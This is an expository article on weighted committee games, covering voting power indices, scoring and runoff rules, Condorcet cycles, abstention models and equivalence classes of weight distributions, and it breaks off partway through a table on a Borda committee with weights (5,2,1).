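# Weighted committee games: voting with unequal weights on more than two alternatives

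## Weighted voting on yes-no questions, and voting rules for several alternatives

Many groups give their members different numbers of votes. Shareholders have one vote per share, the International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes by their financial contributions, and a disciplined party in a parliament casts all its votes as one bloc. Sascha Kurz, Alexander Mayer and Stefan Napel of the University of Bayreuth developed weighted committee games, which are mathematical models of how such groups choose one winner from any number of alternatives under a fixed voting rule. The games extend an older theory that covers only yes-no decisions.

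*Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) begins with a company whose three shareholders own 6, 5 and 2 million shares. If they vote yes or no on a proposal and a simple majority of the 13 million shares decides, no shareholder has a majority alone, but any two do, with 11, 8 or 7 million votes. The outcome is therefore the same as if each had one vote, and the largest shareholder has no more voting power than the smallest despite holding three times as many shares.

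The unequal shares made no difference on a yes-no question, but they do matter if the same shareholders choose a chief executive from three candidates by plurality vote. Each shareholder names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The largest shareholder's favourite wins whenever the two smaller shareholders disagree. The tally is 6:5:2 if all three name different candidates, 11:2 if the second shareholder sides with the first, and 8:5 if the third does. The smaller two can defeat the favourite, by 7 to 6, only if both name the same rival, which happens in two of the nine ways they can fill in their ballots. With equal votes, three different names would produce a tie, and the first shareholder would have no edge over the others.

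### Simple voting games

A *simple voting game* describes a yes-no decision by listing which groups of voters can pass a proposal. Formally, it consists of a set N of n voters and a function v. For every subset S of N, called a *coalition*, v(S) = 1 if the members of S can pass a proposal on their own, and v(S) = 0 if they cannot. Coalitions with v(S) = 1 are *winning* and all others are *losing*. The empty coalition must be losing, the coalition of all voters must be winning, and a winning coalition must stay winning when voters are added.

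That last condition allows a shorter description, which lists only the minimal winning coalitions, those that lose if any one member leaves (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*). For the three shareholders these are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The theory of simple games goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern 1944, reissued 2007), the founding book of game theory, which has a chapter on them and works through the cases with up to five voters.

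A simple voting game is *weighted* if there are voter weights and a quota q such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least q. It is usually written [q; w], where w is the list of weights. The shareholders' game is [7; 6, 5, 2], counting in millions. It is the same game as [2; 1, 1, 1] because the same coalitions win. Napel gives a more extreme example of the same game, [50; 49, 48, 2], in which a voter with 2 votes can do everything that a voter with 49 can.

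A voting rule that does not mention weights can sometimes be expressed with them. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If one ignores abstentions, this is the game with quota 39 in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each of the other ten has weight 1. The five permanent members and four others have a total weight of exactly 39. If one permanent member votes against, the other fourteen members have a total weight of only 38.

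Other rules cannot be represented by weights and a quota q. One example has six voters in three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and passes a proposal if both members of at least one pair support it. The coalitions AB and CDEF both win, so their total weights would have to add up to at least 2q. The coalitions ACE and BDF both lose, so their total weights would have to add up to less than 2q. Both sums count each of the six voters once, so they are equal and no weights can satisfy both conditions. Napel gives the qualified majority rule of the Council of the European Union as a real example of such a rule.

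### The Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

The number of shares is a poor guide to a voter's power, since holders of 6, 5 and 2 million shares can be equally powerful. The two best-known measures of power are both based on *swings*. In a yes-no vote, voter i has a swing at a coalition S of other voters if S loses without i and wins with i.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the share of coalitions at which a voter has a swing:

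PB_i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The bracket is 1 at a swing and 0 otherwise, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that leave i out. Consider the smallest shareholder. The other two can form four coalitions:

| Coalition of the others | Votes without shareholder 3 | Votes with shareholder 3 | Swing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 2 | no |
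| {1} | 6 | 8 | yes |
| {2} | 5 | 7 | yes |
| {1,2} | 11 | 13 | no, it wins already |

Two swings out of four give 1/2, and the count is the same for the other two shareholders, so the index is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). PB_i is the probability that i's vote decides the outcome if every other voter independently tosses a fair coin between yes and no. The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

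Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, took a different route. Their index counts the same swings but gives them unequal weight, depending on the number s of voters in the coalition S:

SS_i = Σ [s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where the sum is again over all S that do not contain i.

The factorials count the orders in which voters can line up to support a motion, the most enthusiastic first. The pivotal voter is the one whose support first completes a majority. If all n! orders are equally likely, SS_i is the probability that voter i is pivotal. In the shareholders' case, the pivotal voter is always the second in line, since one shareholder is too few and two are enough. Each shareholder is second in two of the six possible orders. The formula gives the same result. Each shareholder has two swings, both at coalitions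 with s = 1, and each swing counts 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, so the index is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

These two results are compatible, because 1/2 is a probability and 1/3 is a share. Several voters can be decisive in the same vote, or none, so Penrose-Banzhaf values need not add up to 1, whereas Shapley-Shubik values always do. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that the literature long confused influence over the outcome, which Penrose had in mind, with a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, which Shapley and Shubik took from cooperative game theory. In one of their arguments, they compare majority rule with unanimity for three equal voters. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each voter 1/3 under both rules, but each voter's Penrose-Banzhaf value falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity, because a voter is then decisive only if both others vote yes.

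When the game itself is asymmetric, the indices assign different values to different voters. For [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], Napel reports Penrose-Banzhaf values of 11/16, 5/16 and three times 3/16, and Shapley-Shubik values of 9/20, 1/5 and three times 7/60. If the Penrose-Banzhaf values are rescaled to sum to 1, the largest voter has 0.44, compared with 0.45 under Shapley-Shubik. In a weighted game, neither index ever gives a voter less power than another voter with a smaller weight. Both indices are defined for yes-no votes, so measuring influence over several alternatives requires a broader notion of a swing.

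### Rankings and scoring rules

With three or more alternatives, the standard model replaces each voter's yes or no with a *strict ranking*, an order of all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. There are m! such rankings of m alternatives, so 6 for three alternatives and 120 for five. A *preference profile* lists one ranking for each voter, so three voters and three alternatives allow 6³ = 216 profiles. A voting rule assigns a winner to each profile. In a weighted committee, each voter's ranking counts as many times as the voter has votes.

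An example from *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) shows how much the voting rule matters. A hiring committee has three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes, and five candidates, a, b, c, d and e, have applied. Everyone votes sincerely, that is, by their true ranking.

| Rank | Group 1 (6 votes) | Group 2 (5 votes) | Group 3 (3 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | b | c |
| 2nd | d | c | e |
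| 3rd | e | d | d |
| 4th | c | e | b |
| 5th | b | a | a |

A *scoring rule* assigns a fixed number of points to each rank, never more to a lower rank than to a higher one. Each vote gives every candidate the points for its rank in that vote, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality, Borda and antiplurality are all scoring rules.

**Plurality** gives one point for a first place and nothing for any other. Candidate a wins with 6 points to 5 for b and 3 for c, although groups 2 and 3, which hold 8 of the 14 votes, both rank a last.

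**Borda** gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0 for the last. With five candidates the points are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Candidate d, who is nobody's first choice, gets the job with 6·3 + 5·2 + 3·2 = 34 points, ahead of c with 33, e with 26, a with 24 and b with 23.

**Antiplurality** gives one point for every place except the last, so each voter effectively votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against it wins. Candidate a has 8 votes against it and b has 6, while c, d and e have none. In this literature, ties are usually broken alphabetically, which elects c. Kurz and colleagues point out that this seemingly arbitrary convention conceals nothing if one studies all profiles. If c wins only because of its letter, one can see this by comparing a profile with two letters swapped.

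Multiplying all the points by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the winner. For three alternatives, every scoring rule can therefore take the form (1, s, 0), where s is the number of points for second place and lies between 0 and 1. Plurality is s = 0, Borda is s = 1/2 and antiplurality is s = 1.

*The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) gives an example in which the winner changes with s. Four groups in a sports club, with 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes, choose a leader from Ann, Bob and Clara. The groups with 5 votes and 1 vote rank Bob first, Clara second and Ann third. The group with 4 votes ranks them Ann, Clara, Bob, and the group with 3 ranks them Ann, Bob, Clara. If each vote gives 1 point to the first-ranked candidate, s to the second and 0 to the third, Ann scores 7, Bob 6 + 3s and Clara 10s. Plurality (s = 0) elects Ann, with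 7 points against 6 for Bob and 0 for Clara. Borda (s = 1/2) elects Bob, with 7.5 against 7 for Ann and 5 for Clara. Antiplurality (s = 1) elects Clara, with 10 against 9 for Bob and 7 for Ann. The lead passes from Ann to Bob at s = 1/3 and from Bob to Clara at s = 6/7, so Ann loses under most of these rules even though a majority, 7 of the 13 votes, ranks her first.

### Runoffs

In the hiring committee, candidate a leads the plurality count without a majority. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) note in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* that a plurality is not legally enough in many settings, citing Delaware's corporation law and Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual of meeting procedure.

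**Plurality runoff** deals with this by adding a second vote when no candidate has more than half of the first places. If a candidate does, that candidate wins. Otherwise the two candidates with the most first places, here a and b, face each other. Group 3 has lost its favourite and prefers b to a, so b wins by 8 to 6. France elects its president by plurality runoff.

**Instant runoff**, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting, needs only one round of ballots. Until a candidate has a majority of first places, the rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers those votes to the next remaining candidate in each ranking. In the hiring committee, it eliminates d and e first because nobody ranks them at the top. It then eliminates c, group 3's votes transfer to b, and b again wins by 8 to 6.

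With three candidates the two runoff rules always agree, because striking out the weakest candidate leaves the top two. With four they can part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a compact example. Read as a weighted committee, it has four voters:

| Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

Under plurality runoff, A and B advance to a second vote with 7 and 5 votes, and A wins it by 10 to 9. Under instant runoff, C drops out first, and its 3 votes lift D to 7. B is then last with 5 votes and drops out. B's supporters rank C second, but C is gone, so their votes also pass to D, which beats A by 12 to 7.

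### Pairwise votes, Condorcet winners and cycles

A committee can also compare the candidates two at a time. In the hiring committee, c beats a, d and e by 8 to 6 each, and b by 9 to 5. An alternative that beats every other in this way is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Yet c does not win under plurality, Borda or either runoff rule.

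The **Copeland rule** elects the alternative with the most pairwise wins. It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so here it elects c. Copeland ignores the size of each win, whereas Borda takes it into account, since an alternative's Borda score equals the sum of its votes in all pairwise contests. That sum is 8 + 9 + 8 + 8 = 33 for c and 8 + 9 + 6 + 11 = 34 for d. Although d loses to c head to head, it has a higher Borda score because it beats e by a wide margin.

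Hörner and colleagues give the same rankings to three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, and each of these rules picks the same winner as in the hiring committee. They add that even e could win under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like. They leave approval voting aside because a ranking does not show which candidates a voter would approve.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. If the first three shareholders, with 6, 5 and 2 million votes, rank the candidates cab, abc and bca from best to worst, then a beats b by 11 to 2, b beats c by 7 to 6, and c beats a by 8 to 5, which is a *majority cycle*. Whichever candidate the shareholders choose, a majority would prefer another. This difficulty has long been known as the paradox of voting, and Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, describes it as the lack of an equilibrium.

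Each candidate in the cycle has one pairwise win, so the Copeland rule ends in a three-way tie and alphabetical tie-breaking elects a. The **Schulze rule**, which Kurz and colleagues include in their work on influence, also takes the size of each majority into account. It compares chains of majorities and rates each chain by its weakest link. Candidate c beats a directly with 8 votes and reaches b through a, by links of 8 and 11, so both of its chains have strength 8. Every chain back to c includes the 7 votes for b over c and so has strength 7, which means c wins. If the shareholders had one vote each, all three majorities would be 2 to 1. The Copeland rule would still elect a, but the Schulze rule would also end in a tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking would elect a instead of c.

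## How a weighted committee game is built, and the earlier models it extends

A simple voting game lists the coalitions that can pass a proposal. With three or more candidates, this list is not enough. When shareholders choose a chief executive by plurality, for example, what a group can achieve depends on how everyone else votes. Kurz and colleagues therefore describe a committee by the winner it elects for each possible preference profile.

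A *committee game* is a combination (N, A, ρ), where N is the set of n voters, A is the set of m alternatives, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a function that assigns one winner to each profile. A profile consists of the rankings that the voters submit, whether or not they are sincere. One can picture ρ as a table that lists the winner for every profile. Any procedure that fills the table defines a committee game, even one that gives the chair special rights or always elects the same candidate. A procedure may also ignore most of the information in the rankings. Plurality, for example, uses only first choices, so voters need only name their favourites.

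Simple voting games are committee games with two alternatives, 1 for the proposal and 0 for the status quo, that meet two conditions. Each alternative must win at some profile, and a voter who switches from 0 to 1 must never turn a victory for 1 into a defeat. A coalition is winning if 1 wins whenever all its members prefer it.

### Copying each ranking

In many real committees, ρ does not treat the voters alike. One reason, which Mayer (2018) notes in *Essays on Voting Power*, is that some members may have procedural privileges such as a veto. The other is that voters may have unequal weights. Whether these weights come from shares or party blocs makes no mathematical difference, since in both cases every vote counts equally but some voters cast more of them.

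Kurz and colleagues build such committees from an *anonymous* rule r, one under which the winner stays the same if voters exchange their rankings. Plurality, Borda, antiplurality, Copeland and the runoff rules are all anonymous. The rule must work for any number of ballots, because the construction multiplies them. Each voter i also has a weight wᵢ, a whole number that may be zero. The weighted rule r|w then takes three steps:

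1. Each voter i submits one ranking Pᵢ.
2. The committee copies Pᵢ wᵢ times, which produces w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ballots in all.
3. It applies r to these ballots, and the winner under r is the committee's choice.

In symbols,

r|w(P₁, …, Pₙ) = r(P₁, …, P₁, P₂, …, P₂, …, Pₙ, …, Pₙ), with wᵢ copies of each Pᵢ.

The combination (N, A, r|w) is a *weighted committee game*. The game is called a plurality committee if r is plurality rule, and Borda, Copeland and antiplurality committees are named likewise. If every weight is 1, r|w is the same as r. Requiring whole-number weights is no real restriction, because only the proportions matter under these rules. For example, shares of 48%, 24% and 28% become weights of 12, 6 and 7.

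A committee with weights (6,5,2) is an ordinary election with 13 ballots, always cast in bundles of 6, 5 and 2 identical ballots. If a rule has a desirable property for every list of ballots, it therefore also has that property when the ballots come in bundles. For example, a plurality winner still wins if one more ballot, or a whole bundle, moves that candidate to the top.

A committee game is *r-weighted* if, for some list of weights w, ρ and r|w agree at every profile. Many committee games, such as the yes-no game with six voters in three pairs, are not r-weighted for any familiar rule. Kurz and colleagues note that every yes-no game with up to three voters can be represented by weights and a quota, but some with four or more voters cannot. The rules of Hong Kong's Legislative Council have no such representation.

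### One profile, four winners

To show how much depends on r, Kurz and colleagues take four voters with weights w = (5,3,2,2) and five alternatives:

| Rank | Voter 1 (5 votes) | Voter 2 (3 votes) | Voter 3 (2 votes) | Voter 4 (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | d | b | c | c |
| 2nd | e | c | e | b |
| 3rd | b | e | a | a |
| 4th | a | a | d | d |
| 5th | c | d | b | e |

After copying, there are twelve ballots, five of them reading debac, three bcead, two ceadb and two cbade. Each rule counts something different on these ballots:

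| Alternative | Last places (antiplurality) | Borda points | Pairwise wins (Copeland) | First places (plurality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | **0** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | **28** | 2 | 3 |
| c | 5 | 25 | **3** | 4 |
| d | 3 | 24 | 2 | **5** |
| e | 2 | 27 | 2 | 0 |

Antiplurality elects a, because no voter ranks it last. Borda elects b, which gets 28 points, 5·2 from voter 1, 3·4 from voter 2, none from voter 3 and 2·3 from voter 4. Copeland elects c, which beats each of a, d and e by 7 to 5 and loses only to b, by 8 to 4. Plurality elects d with the five votes of voter 1. There is no Condorcet winner, since every alternative loses at least one pairwise vote.

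The winner at this profile depends on the weights as well as the rule. If each of the four voters had one vote, the winner would change under two of the four rules. Plurality would elect c with two first places, and Borda would elect c with 11 points to 9 for b. Antiplurality would still elect a, and Copeland would still elect c.

Kurz and colleagues also give an example, including the runoff rules, in which five rules elect five different winners from the same votes. The weights are (5,4,3,2) and the rankings are cbaed, dabec, ebadc and aedbc. Borda elects a with 36 points, and Copeland elects b, which beats every other alternative. Plurality elects c with 5 of the 14 votes. In a plurality runoff, d defeats c by 9 to 5. Instant runoff eliminates b, then a, then d, and finally e defeats c, also by 9 to 5.

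### Why a fixed order for ties loses nothing

A committee game has exactly one winner in every row, but all of these rules can end in ties, so Kurz and colleagues break ties alphabetically. With three alternatives, recording the whole set of tied alternatives instead would give each row seven possible entries (three single winners, three pairs and the set of all three) rather than three, and an exhaustive search through possible committees would take much longer.

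Mayer explains how to recover the ties from the winners at other profiles. If b wins at some profile, it cannot have tied with a, because a would then have won. To check whether b tied with c, one swaps b and c in every voter's ranking and looks up the winner at the new profile. If b had beaten c outright, c now has b's old score and wins. If the two were tied, they are still tied, and b wins again.

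For example, suppose three voters with one vote each submit abc, bca and cab. Each alternative has one first place, so plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking elects a. Exchanging a and b in all three rankings gives bac, acb and cba, and a wins again, which shows that there was a tie. If the voters instead submit abc, acb and bca, a wins with two first places, and the same exchange makes b the winner.

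Every rule with alphabetical tie-breaking corresponds to exactly one version that reports all tied alternatives. If two lists of weights always give the same winners under alphabetical tie-breaking, they also always give the same sets of tied alternatives. Kurz and colleagues add that the same is true if the committee breaks ties by drawing lots with equal chances.

At a single profile, the convention favours alternatives early in the alphabet, whereas a chair's casting vote favours a voter. In a yes-no vote among four otherwise equal members, the casting vote has the same effect as giving the chair a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 each.

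### Two alternatives

With only two alternatives, the four rules choose the same winner. A first place for one alternative is a last place for the other, so plurality and antiplurality agree. Borda gives 1 point for first place and 0 for second, as plurality does, and Copeland requires only one pairwise vote. Kurz and colleagues express this result using the simple voting game [q; w], where q is half of the total weight. Under each rule, alternative a₁ wins exactly when the voters who prefer it to a₂ form a winning coalition in this game.

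For the shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes, q is 6.5. Since votes come in whole millions, this is the same game as [7; 6, 5, 2]. When the total is even, the tie-breaking rule can matter. With weights (2,1,1), two of the four votes are enough for a₁ but not for a₂, so voter 1 alone can secure a₁, and so can voters 2 and 3 together.

The four rules therefore cover only those yes-no games in which a simple majority decides, which excludes the UN Security Council. In a simple majority game, if the voters divide into two camps, at least one camp has half of the votes or more and can secure a₁. In the Security Council, neither a permanent member alone nor the other fourteen members together can pass a resolution. Including the Council would require a different anonymous rule r, such as one that passes a resolution only if at least 39 of every 45 ballots support it. With weights of 7 for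 each permanent member and 1 for each of the others, this rule reproduces the Council's yes-no game.

### Abstention and absence

Kurz and colleagues were not the first to extend simple voting games. Earlier researchers had given voters more options, allowed more outcomes, or both:

| Model | What one voter can submit | What the group can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting game | yes or no | pass or reject |
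| Ternary game | yes, abstain or no | pass or reject |
| Quaternary game | yes, abstain, no or stay away | pass or reject |
| (j,k) game | one of j ordered levels of approval | one of k ordered levels |
| Multicandidate game, simple r-game, weighted plurality game | the name of one candidate | one candidate |
| Committee game | a strict ranking of m alternatives | one alternative |

The representation of the Security Council with quota 39 counts an abstention as a vote against. This is wrong for permanent members, whose abstention is not a veto. Bolger (1993), in *A Value for Games with n Players and r Alternatives*, notes that a motion passed in November 1990 although China abstained.

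Machover, in *Response to Braham and Steffen*, reports that the literature on voting power almost always misdescribed such rules, including those of the US legislature, by treating an abstention as a no. He suggests that scholars failed to notice abstention in the rules they were describing because they considered it irrational.

Machover and Felsenthal (1997), in *Ternary Voting Games*, added abstention as a third option. In their model, the outcome depends on who votes yes, who abstains and who votes no. Any simple voting game can be rewritten in this form, but not the other way round. In *A value for j-cooperative games*, Freixas repeats an example in which a bill passes if voter a supports it and at least one of voters b and c does not oppose it. The bill passes in 8 of the 27 possible combinations of votes. When a supports the bill, it fails if b and c both vote no but passes if both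 abstain, a distinction that a yes-no game cannot represent.

Adding abstention as a third option can greatly change estimates of power. Bolger extends the Shapley-Shubik approach to any number of options and, with abstention allowed, calculates a value of 0.1632 for each permanent member of the Security Council and 0.0184 for each other member, a ratio of about 9 to 1. When members can only vote yes or no, the Shapley-Shubik index is about 0.196 for a permanent member and 0.0019 for another member, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Bolger's value equals the Shapley-Shubik index when there are two options, so the difference is due to the third. A permanent member that abstains instead of voting yes withdraws one vote, as any other member would, and it casts a veto only by voting no.

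Adding abstention also makes voting power harder to measure. The Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes that yes and no are equally likely, which Machover justifies by the symmetry between a proposition and its negation. He and Felsenthal gave yes, no and abstention a probability of 1/3 each. Machover concedes that this has no solid conceptual justification and that 1/3 seems unrealistically high for abstention. Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen proposed a different model, in which each voter first decides whether to take part and, if so, votes yes or no. Their model is a collection of simple voting games, one for each possible group of participants. Machover considers both approaches legitimate but finds the same problem in Braham and Steffen's, since equal chances of taking part and staying out would make abstention even more common.

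Abstaining in the chamber may also have a different effect from staying at home. Laruelle and Valenciano's *Quaternary dichotomous voting rules* therefore lets each voter vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away, though the outcome is still pass or reject. Their *Majorities with a quorum* (2010) compares real parliaments. The Swedish parliament requires more yes votes than no votes, whereas the Finnish parliament requires yes votes from more than half of the members present.

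Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 30 vote yes, 25 vote no, 15 abstain and 30 stay away. The proposal passes under the Swedish rule by 30 to 25. It fails under the Finnish rule, because 30 is less than half of the 70 members present. If the 15 abstainers had stayed away too, only 55 members would have been present, and the proposal would have passed under both rules.

With a quorum, the four options may have no fixed order from most to least supportive. Laruelle and Valenciano describe an Austrian rule under which more than half of all members must vote yes or no, and the yes votes must outnumber the no votes. In a chamber of 100, a proposal with 40 votes for and 12 against passes. If two of the opponents stay away, only 50 members vote and the proposal fails, so absence harms it more than a no vote does. But if there are 40 votes for and 39 against, an absent opponent can defeat the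 proposal by coming in to vote no. Artabe Echevarria, Laruelle and Valenciano Llovera (2011), in *Preferences, actions and voting rules*, point out that knowing what voters want is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

### Ordered levels of approval

In 2003, Josep Freixas and William Zwicker introduced a more general model, the *(j,k) simple game*. Each voter chooses one of j ordered levels of approval, and the group's decision is one of k ordered levels. Raising a voter's level of approval never lowers the outcome. A (2,2) game is a simple voting game, and a (3,2) game is a ternary game in which abstention lies between yes and no. The Austrian rule does not fit this model, because staying away is sometimes worse for a proposal than a no vote and sometimes better.

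The model suits decisions about quantities. Mayer mentions grades, interest rates and budgets. Freixas gives a similar example outside voting, where the "voters" are the two parts of a test. Each part has eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, and the total is 6 times the first score plus 4 times the second. Scores of 7 and 5 give 62 points out of 100.

Some rules in this family resemble vetoes. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020) defines a class of (j,k) games in which the outcome is the highest level if certain voters all reach a minimum level of approval, and the lowest level otherwise. The minimum can differ between voters, so a rule might require one voter to be strongly in favor and another merely not to be outright opposed.

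Many sets of alternatives, however, have no natural order. Kurz and colleagues give the examples of candidates for office, policy programmes and locations for a facility. These differ in several respects at once, and a vote for candidate b is not a level of approval halfway between a vote for a and a vote for c.

### Voting for one of several candidates

Edward Bolger began to study such choices in the 1980s under the name *multicandidate voting games*. In his 1993 version, each of n voters chooses exactly one of r alternatives, which need not be ordered. The result is an *arrangement*, a list of the groups that chose the first alternative, the second, and so on. The game specifies which groups win in each arrangement. A winning group must still win if voters from other groups join it.

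A weighted committee game can represent how a voter's success under plurality voting depends on how the others vote, which a list of winning coalitions cannot. For example, in a committee with weights (5,3,2,2), voter 1 chooses d, voter 2 chooses b, and voters 3 and 4 choose c. Alternative d wins with 5 votes, against 3 for b and 4 for c, although only voter 1 supports it. If voter 2 also chose c, c would beat d by 7 votes to 5.

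Amer, Carreras and Magaña took up Bolger's approach in 1998 with *simple r-games*, and Chua, Ueng and Huang studied *weighted plurality games* in 2002. Mayer considers the models of Bolger and of Amer and colleagues the closest relatives of weighted committee games. Plurality committees already appear in both, as "simple plurality games" and "relative majority r-games". The earlier researchers mainly wanted to measure power, whereas Kurz and colleagues first asked how many different games there are.

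The earlier measures of power also have a different form. Bolger calculates a separate value for each voter and each alternative, so a voter can have one value for yes and another for no. Amer and his co-authors extended the Penrose-Banzhaf index, and Freixas notes that their version also refers to a particular alternative. Bolger's *Characterizations of two power indices for voting games with r alternatives* (2002) later gave axioms for an extension of the same index.

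Committee games go beyond all these models because the winner can depend on complete rankings. Four voters choosing among five candidates can vote in 5⁴ = 625 ways if each names one candidate, but in 120⁴ ways, more than 207 million, if each ranks all five. Plurality uses only each voter's first choice, while Borda, Copeland, antiplurality and the runoff rules require information about lower-ranked candidates.

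In the example with weights (5,3,2,2), suppose voter 4 swaps b and e, submitting ceadb instead of cbade. All four voters still name the same favourites, so the arrangement stays the same and plurality still elects d. Under Borda, however, b loses 6 points and e gains 6, so e now wins with 33. A model in which voters only name a candidate cannot represent this change of winner.

### What coalitions can force or block

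Social choice theorists had also developed ways to describe power over several alternatives without reducing it to yes-no votes. Hervé Moulin's *veto functions*, from 1981, describe which outcomes a coalition can prevent if its members coordinate. Bezalel Peleg's *effectivity functions*, from a 1984 book, list the sets of alternatives to which each coalition can confine the outcome. The two are closely related because blocking an alternative means confining the outcome to the others.

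In the committee with weights (5,3,2,2), a voter's power to block an alternative depends on the voting rule. Under antiplurality with five alternatives, every voter can block any one alternative by ranking it last. Suppose voter 4, who has only two votes, ranks d last. The other three voters can rank at most three other alternatives last, so at least one alternative has no votes against it and d cannot win. Under plurality, even voter 1 cannot block an alternative alone, because the other three voters have seven votes together and can elect any alternative they agree on.

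But the same descriptions miss other differences. Under both plurality and Copeland, any coalition with at least seven of the twelve votes can elect any alternative by ranking it first, so the remaining voters cannot guarantee or block anything. The two rules therefore have identical effectivity functions in this committee, although plurality elects d and Copeland elects c at the profile above. Voter 1's advantage under plurality arises when the other voters disagree, which does not affect what a coalition can guarantee.

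For this reason, effectivity functions do not replace a measure of how often a voter affects the outcome. Kurz and colleagues instead follow Penrose, Banzhaf, Shapley and Shubik in expressing each voter's influence as a single number between 0 and 1. Research on vetoes continues separately in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, where Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) examine two families of veto-based voting rules and ask, among other things, whether they satisfy monotonicity.

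### Limits of the committee model

Committee games contain more information about preferences than the earlier models, but they exclude some ballots that those models allow. Every voter must submit a complete ranking without ties. A shareholder who likes one candidate and is indifferent between the other two must still put one of them last, which affects the scores under Borda and antiplurality. Machover observes that social choice theory generally treats such indifference as perfectly rational.

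Voters also cannot abstain. One can represent an absent voter by setting its weight to zero, but this produces a different committee. If voter 3 is absent in the example, the weights become (5,3,0,2), and Copeland elects b, voter 3's last choice, instead of c, its first. A committee with uncertain attendance is therefore a collection of weighted committee games, one for each group of voters who might attend. Braham and Steffen model yes-no votes in much the same way. To average over these games, one must again decide how likely each voter is to be absent.

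The model is also limited to decisions with a single winner. A club that elects three board members at once, or a jury that ranks all the entries in a competition, needs a different kind of function. Kurz and colleagues leave aside *social welfare functions*, which turn the voters' rankings into a group ranking, though they expect that their approach could be extended to these functions.

Finally, the set of alternatives is fixed, so a committee game cannot be used to determine who would win if a candidate withdrew. In the example with weights (5,3,2,2), Borda elects b with 28 points, and e comes second with 27. If b withdraws and the committee applies Borda to the remaining four candidates, c wins instead of e, by 21 points to 20.

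## When different weights lead to the same decisions

The shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes decide yes-no questions as if each had one vote, but not when they choose from three candidates by plurality. Whether unequal votes have any effect therefore depends on the voting rule and the number of alternatives.

Kurz and colleagues call two committees *equivalent* if they elect the same winner at every preference profile. A proof of equivalence has to cover every profile, and there are 216 of them with three voters and three alternatives. Under plurality with three alternatives, for example, the weights (6,5,2) and (12,6,7) are equivalent because in both committees voter 1's favourite wins unless the other two voters agree on a different alternative.

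*Structural equivalence* also disregards labels. Copeland committees with weights (3,1,1) and (1,3,1) differ greatly from voter 1's point of view, but both consist of one voter who always gets its way and two who have no effect. An *equivalence class* contains all weight distributions that are structurally equivalent under one rule for a fixed number of alternatives. The usual name for a class is its member with the smallest whole numbers. For three voters and two alternatives, there are four classes:

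| Class | Weights that belong to it |
|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | one voter has more than half of the votes |
| (1,1,0) | two voters have half each, and the third has none |
| (2,1,1) | one voter has exactly half, and the other two share the rest |
| (1,1,1) | every voter has less than half |

The same idea exists for yes-no votes with any quota. *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) treats a quota and a list of weights as a point in space, and defines a weighted game as the set of all points with the same winning coalitions. Multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same positive number gives a different point but the same game.

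Anything that depends only on who wins at each profile is the same throughout a class, including each voter's power and its opportunities to gain from misreporting its preferences. A reform can therefore move votes from one member to another without changing any decision. Mayer and Napel (2021), in *Weighted Scoring Committees*, remark that members who lose votes may call such a reform a success, while those who gain votes may see it differently. They also mention opinion polls, where an error in the estimated size of each group matters less if the true sizes lie well inside a large class than if they lie on its edge.

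### The Borda class of (5,2,1)

One can find all members of a class by writing down the conditions on the weights for each profile. Kurz and colleagues do this for a Borda committee with weights (5,2,1) and three alternatives, where the ranks are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. They look for all weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ that produce the same winners as (5,2,1) for every profile.

Suppose the three voters submit cab, bac and abc. Alternative a is second for voters 1 and 2 and first for voter 3, so it scores w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃, which is 9 for the weights (5,2,1). Alternative b scores 2w₂ + w₃ = 5, and c scores 2w₁ = 10. Since c wins, any equivalent weights must satisfy two inequalities:

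2w₁ > w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ and 2w₁ > 2w₂ + w₃.

Both are strict because c comes last in the alphabet and would lose a tie. An alternative that comes before its rival needs only as many points.

Every profile gives two inequalities of this kind, so the 216 profiles give 432. Four profiles turn out to be enough. The last column lists the one inequality from each that matters, after simplification:

| Rankings of voters 1, 2, 3 | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner | Condition |
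|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab, bac, abc | 9 | 5 | 10 | c | w₁ > w₂ + 2w₃ |
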